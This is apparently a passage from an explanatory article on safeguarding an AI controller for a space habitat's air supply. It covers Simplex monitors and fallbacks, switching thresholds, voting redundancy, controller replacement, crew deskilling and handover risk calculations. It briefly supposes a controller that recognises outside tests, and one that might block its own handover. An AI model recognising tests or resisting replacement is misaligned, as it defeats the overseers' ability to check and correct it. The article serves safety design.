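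On Mars, the crew would largely lose this help in an emergency. Parisi's timeline allows about 20 minutes for a message to reach Earth, 15 minutes to work on the problem and 20 minutes for the reply. In those 55 minutes, carbon dioxide in the habitat could rise by 1,100 ppm. The advice would still arrive in time if the level started at 2,000 ppm, but from 4,000 ppm it would pass the limit before the reply came. Wu adds in *When Earth is a Pale Blue Dot* that communication would sometimes fail altogether.

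Vera expects such crews to make urgent decisions alone, such as whether to restart a critical system that has shut down, and notes that there is almost no research on, or experience with, tasks like these under long delays. NASA has begun to study the problem. *A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations* describes a simulated deep-space habitat in which a crew and a distant control centre operate the life support together.

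The station's experience suggests that simple control can keep people alive if enough of them are there to look after it. Jones cites his earlier work with a colleague, which concluded that simple, low-level methods were adequate and that advanced control added complexity without clearly improving reliability. However, he expects systems with tighter recycling and smaller reserves to need more capable control. A habitat might therefore use an AI controller for everyday efficiency and keep a simple one for emergencies.

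### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture combines the two by letting a capable but unverified controller run a machine for as long as a simpler, verified one could still take over and keep it safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha published an influential account of it in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the simpler controller while gaining the features of the more capable one.

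Besides the two controllers, Simplex needs a monitor, a small verified program that decides which of them operates the valves. At every check:

1. The main controller proposes a setting.
2. The monitor calculates how bad the air could get by the next check if that setting takes effect.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the air within its limits from there, the monitor passes the setting to the valves.
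4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the setting and gives the fallback control of the valves.

The fallback's recoverable region, as engineers call it, is the set of conditions in which it can take over and keep the plant safe. This region is smaller than the set of safe conditions. For example, air at 4,990 ppm is within the 5,000 ppm limit, but if the filters take half an hour to start, no controller can keep it from exceeding that limit.

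The monitor doesn't have to determine whether a setting is the best one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A short checking program prevents it from adding, changing or losing items and confirms that the finished list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the items instead. A controller is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct, so the monitor checks only whether the system could still recover from it.

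Aircraft already use fallback controllers. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A fallback can also be very crude. In Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a predefined roll and pull-up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

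### When the monitor should switch

Suppose the habitat's fallback runs a separate bank of filters at full power until the air is clean. The filters need 30 minutes to warm up, during which carbon dioxide could rise by 30 × 20 = 600 ppm. The fallback can therefore rescue the air from any level up to 4,400. The monitor checks once a minute, so the level could also rise by 20 between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual precaution, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that conditions can change in one step:

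switching level = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + switching time)

= 5,000 − 20 × (1 + 30) = 4,380 ppm

If the monitor switches as soon as the reading reaches 4,380, the level should not pass 5,000, even if the main controller has completely stopped cleaning the air. This guarantee depends on the numbers being accurate and the equipment working.

| Situation | True level when the monitor reads 4,380 | Highest level the air could reach |
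|---|---|---|
| Everything works as designed | 4,380 | 5,000 |
| The sensor reads 10% low | 4,867 | 5,487 |
| The sensor has reset its scale and reads 1,600 too low | 5,980 | 6,600 |
| Ninety residents, so the level rises by up to 30 a minute | 4,380 | 5,310 |
| The sensor is stuck at 2,000 | The reading never gets there | Keeps rising |
| The monitor has crashed | No working monitor | Keeps rising |

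With ninety residents, the monitor, sensor and fallback all work as the engineers verified them, but the air still becomes unsafe. Drift can therefore invalidate the safety proof as well as the main controller's forecasts. The engineers need to recalculate the switching level whenever the population changes. For ninety residents, it should be 4,070.

They can allow for a sensor that reads up to 10% low by switching at a reading of 3,942. A stuck sensor needs a different check, such as an alarm that sounds if the reading stays the same while people wake, exercise and sleep. The monitor, like any second check on the controller, needs its own sensor.

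The design is vulnerable to crashes because the monitor and fallback have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in a shared operating system can stop either of them and leave the machine unprotected. To prevent this, Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt or delay the simple components, and suggests building the simple controller directly into a chip so that it needs no operating system. The fallback also needs regular proof tests because it rarely takes control.

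A switching level can also be too cautious. If the monitor switched at 2,100, the residents would rarely benefit from the better controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this balance as central because the success of Simplex depends on switching rules that are safe without giving up too much performance.

Switching back to the main controller also needs a rule. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below 4,380, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a waiting period for the system to settle under the fallback. In the habitat, a wait is enough after a brief surge, but if the engineers suspect degradation, the main controller should also pass a retest before resuming control.

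Simplex enforces limits, so it can miss a decline that stays within them. A controller that used to hold the air at 2,000 and now lets it hover at 4,300 would never trigger the switch. The engineers should record how close the level comes to the threshold each day, which would reveal the decline long before an emergency.

### Three computers and a vote

Another common protection is to run the controller on three computers and use the setting that at least two agree on. If the settings are numbers that may not match exactly, the system can use the middle one. With valve settings of 40%, 41% and 95%, it would use 41%, and the engineers would know which computer to inspect.

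Suppose each computer miscalculates once in 1,000 settings, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 in a million

Voting among three computers protects very well against a worn chip but not against an error in the model, because three sound computers with the same weights and the same readings will all vote for the same wrong setting. The Boeing 787's generator controllers had the same weakness and could all have shut down together after 248 days. Nightly learning doesn't make the copies independent if they all learn from the same log.

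Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ, and language models share many errors. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of that name, adds that a developer with a fixed budget who writes several versions has less to spend on each, so diversity can raise or lower reliability. In Sha's analysis, a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The Boeing 777 combines what Sha calls triple-triple redundancy against hardware faults with two different sets of control laws.

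### Replacing the controller while it runs

If the controller has degraded, the engineers have to replace it without interrupting the air supply. The Simplex architecture suits this job because engineers at Carnegie Mellon University designed it for changing control software safely while a system runs (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*).

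The habitat's engineers could begin by running the new controller alongside the old one. Both receive the same sensor readings, but the new controller's settings are only recorded. The engineers then examine every large disagreement. They shouldn't assume that the old controller was right, since they are replacing it because they doubt it. An independent calculation of how much air the residents need can help settle which setting was better.

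Running a second controller alongside the old one shows only how the air responded to the old controller's settings, as the habitat's log does. The comparison may also miss rare events. If leaks happen once every two years on average, a month's comparison has only about a 4% chance of including one, so the engineers must add simulated leaks.

Next, the new controller could operate the real valves for an hour while the engineers are present, then for a day, then for a week that includes the residents' busiest times. The monitor and fallback remain in place throughout. The engineers should keep the old controller ready until the new one has passed its full retest, and change nothing else in the meantime.

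### Can people still take over?

The last resort is for the crew to run the filters by hand. Whoever approves the system might assume that they can do this because they once learned how. After ten years, some of those people may have left, and the others may not have operated a valve since their training.

The best-known recent evidence that unaided performance can fall comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this rate at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks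 suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

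This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where some of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference wasn't significant after adjustment. The AI may have only partly made up for reduced attention, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

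A larger study from Norway found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
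|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) likewise found no fall in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital, though doctors may improve with practice in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

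Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be a lapse of attention that ends once the AI is withdrawn. That would be better news for hospitals than for the habitat, whose crew would have to take over suddenly after relying on the controller up to that minute. The comparison is loose, because the doctors never stopped performing colonoscopies, while the crew may go years without controlling the air by hand.

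The Polish results still need confirmation. The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The letter recommends scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. Both precautions are easy enough to adopt before the evidence is settled.

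In the habitat, the crew could run the air system by hand for a few hours every month, on different shifts, with the fallback on standby. The engineers should record how long each takeover lasts and how many mistakes the crew makes. The plan also has to have the crew take over early, while they can still think clearly.

### When handing over is safer

Handing over has its own dangers. Somebody may open the wrong valve, or the fallback may fail to start. The engineers therefore have to compare three quantities:

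- p, the probability that the controller has degraded
- d, the risk that a degraded controller causes a fatal event before the next test
- h, the risk of a fatal event if they hand over, including the time on the fallback until that test

If a healthy controller's risk is negligible, carrying on has a risk of p × d. Handing over is safer when

p > h / d

If h is 0.1% and d is 5%, the threshold is 0.1 / 5 = 2%. The engineers should therefore hand over long before they think degradation is likely. The table applies this to a controller that, before any checks, had a 10% chance of being degraded.

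| Latest evidence | Chance of degradation | Risk of carrying on | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 10% | 0.5% | Hand over |
| The controller reports no fault | 8.2% | 0.41% | Hand over |
| It passes an outside test, but recognises half of such tests | 5.6% | 0.28% | Hand over |
| It passes an outside test that it can't recognise | 0.6% | 0.03% | Carry on |

The result depends heavily on the crew's skill. If they are out of practice and h rises to 1%, the threshold becomes 20%. A 10% chance of degradation would then fall below the threshold, and the crew would be safer keeping the controller even though they have good reason to distrust it.

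The engineers may also be able to test before they decide. Suppose the next scheduled test is 30 days away, but within a day they can run one that detects 95% of faults and has a 1% false alarm rate. If d is spread evenly over the month, testing first and handing over only after a bad result gives a total risk of about 0.05%, half that of an immediate handover. This works only if the fault is unlikely to kill anyone that day, so if carbon dioxide is already rising, they should hand over first.

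Nobody will know these numbers precisely. As d rises from 1% to 10%, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. A healthy controller may also carry some risk, r, which changes the rule to p > (h − r) / (d − r). With r at 0.05%, the threshold falls from 2% to about 1%.

### Who should decide

The controller should not decide whether it stays in charge, because a fault that lowered its estimate of p would also keep the faulty controller running. It should be able to request a handover but not block one. The switch therefore needs its own wiring, outside the controller's software.

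Who should act depends on how much time there is. When the air is minutes from the switching level, the monitor has to act automatically. When a test result or an odd pattern of settings raises doubts over several hours, a named officer on duty should apply a threshold that the engineers wrote down in advance. The decision to restore or replace the controller can usually wait for specialists elsewhere. Vera, in *From Space to Street*, divides the work on a Mars mission similarly: the crew solves problems flexibly, and the ground team handles everything that isn't urgent.

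Ordering a handover should be easier than reversing one. Any trained crew member could start one, but the controller would return only after it passed a retest and someone independent of the company that runs the habitat agreed. Needless handovers are dangerous too. If each carries a 0.1% risk, twenty in a year would carry a combined risk of about 2%, so the engineers should find and fix the cause of every false alarm.

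The officer on duty breathes the same air as everyone else, so the handover should begin automatically if they don't respond to an alarm within five minutes. In the example, that wait adds at most 100 ppm of carbon dioxide, which the engineers can subtract from the switching level beforehand.
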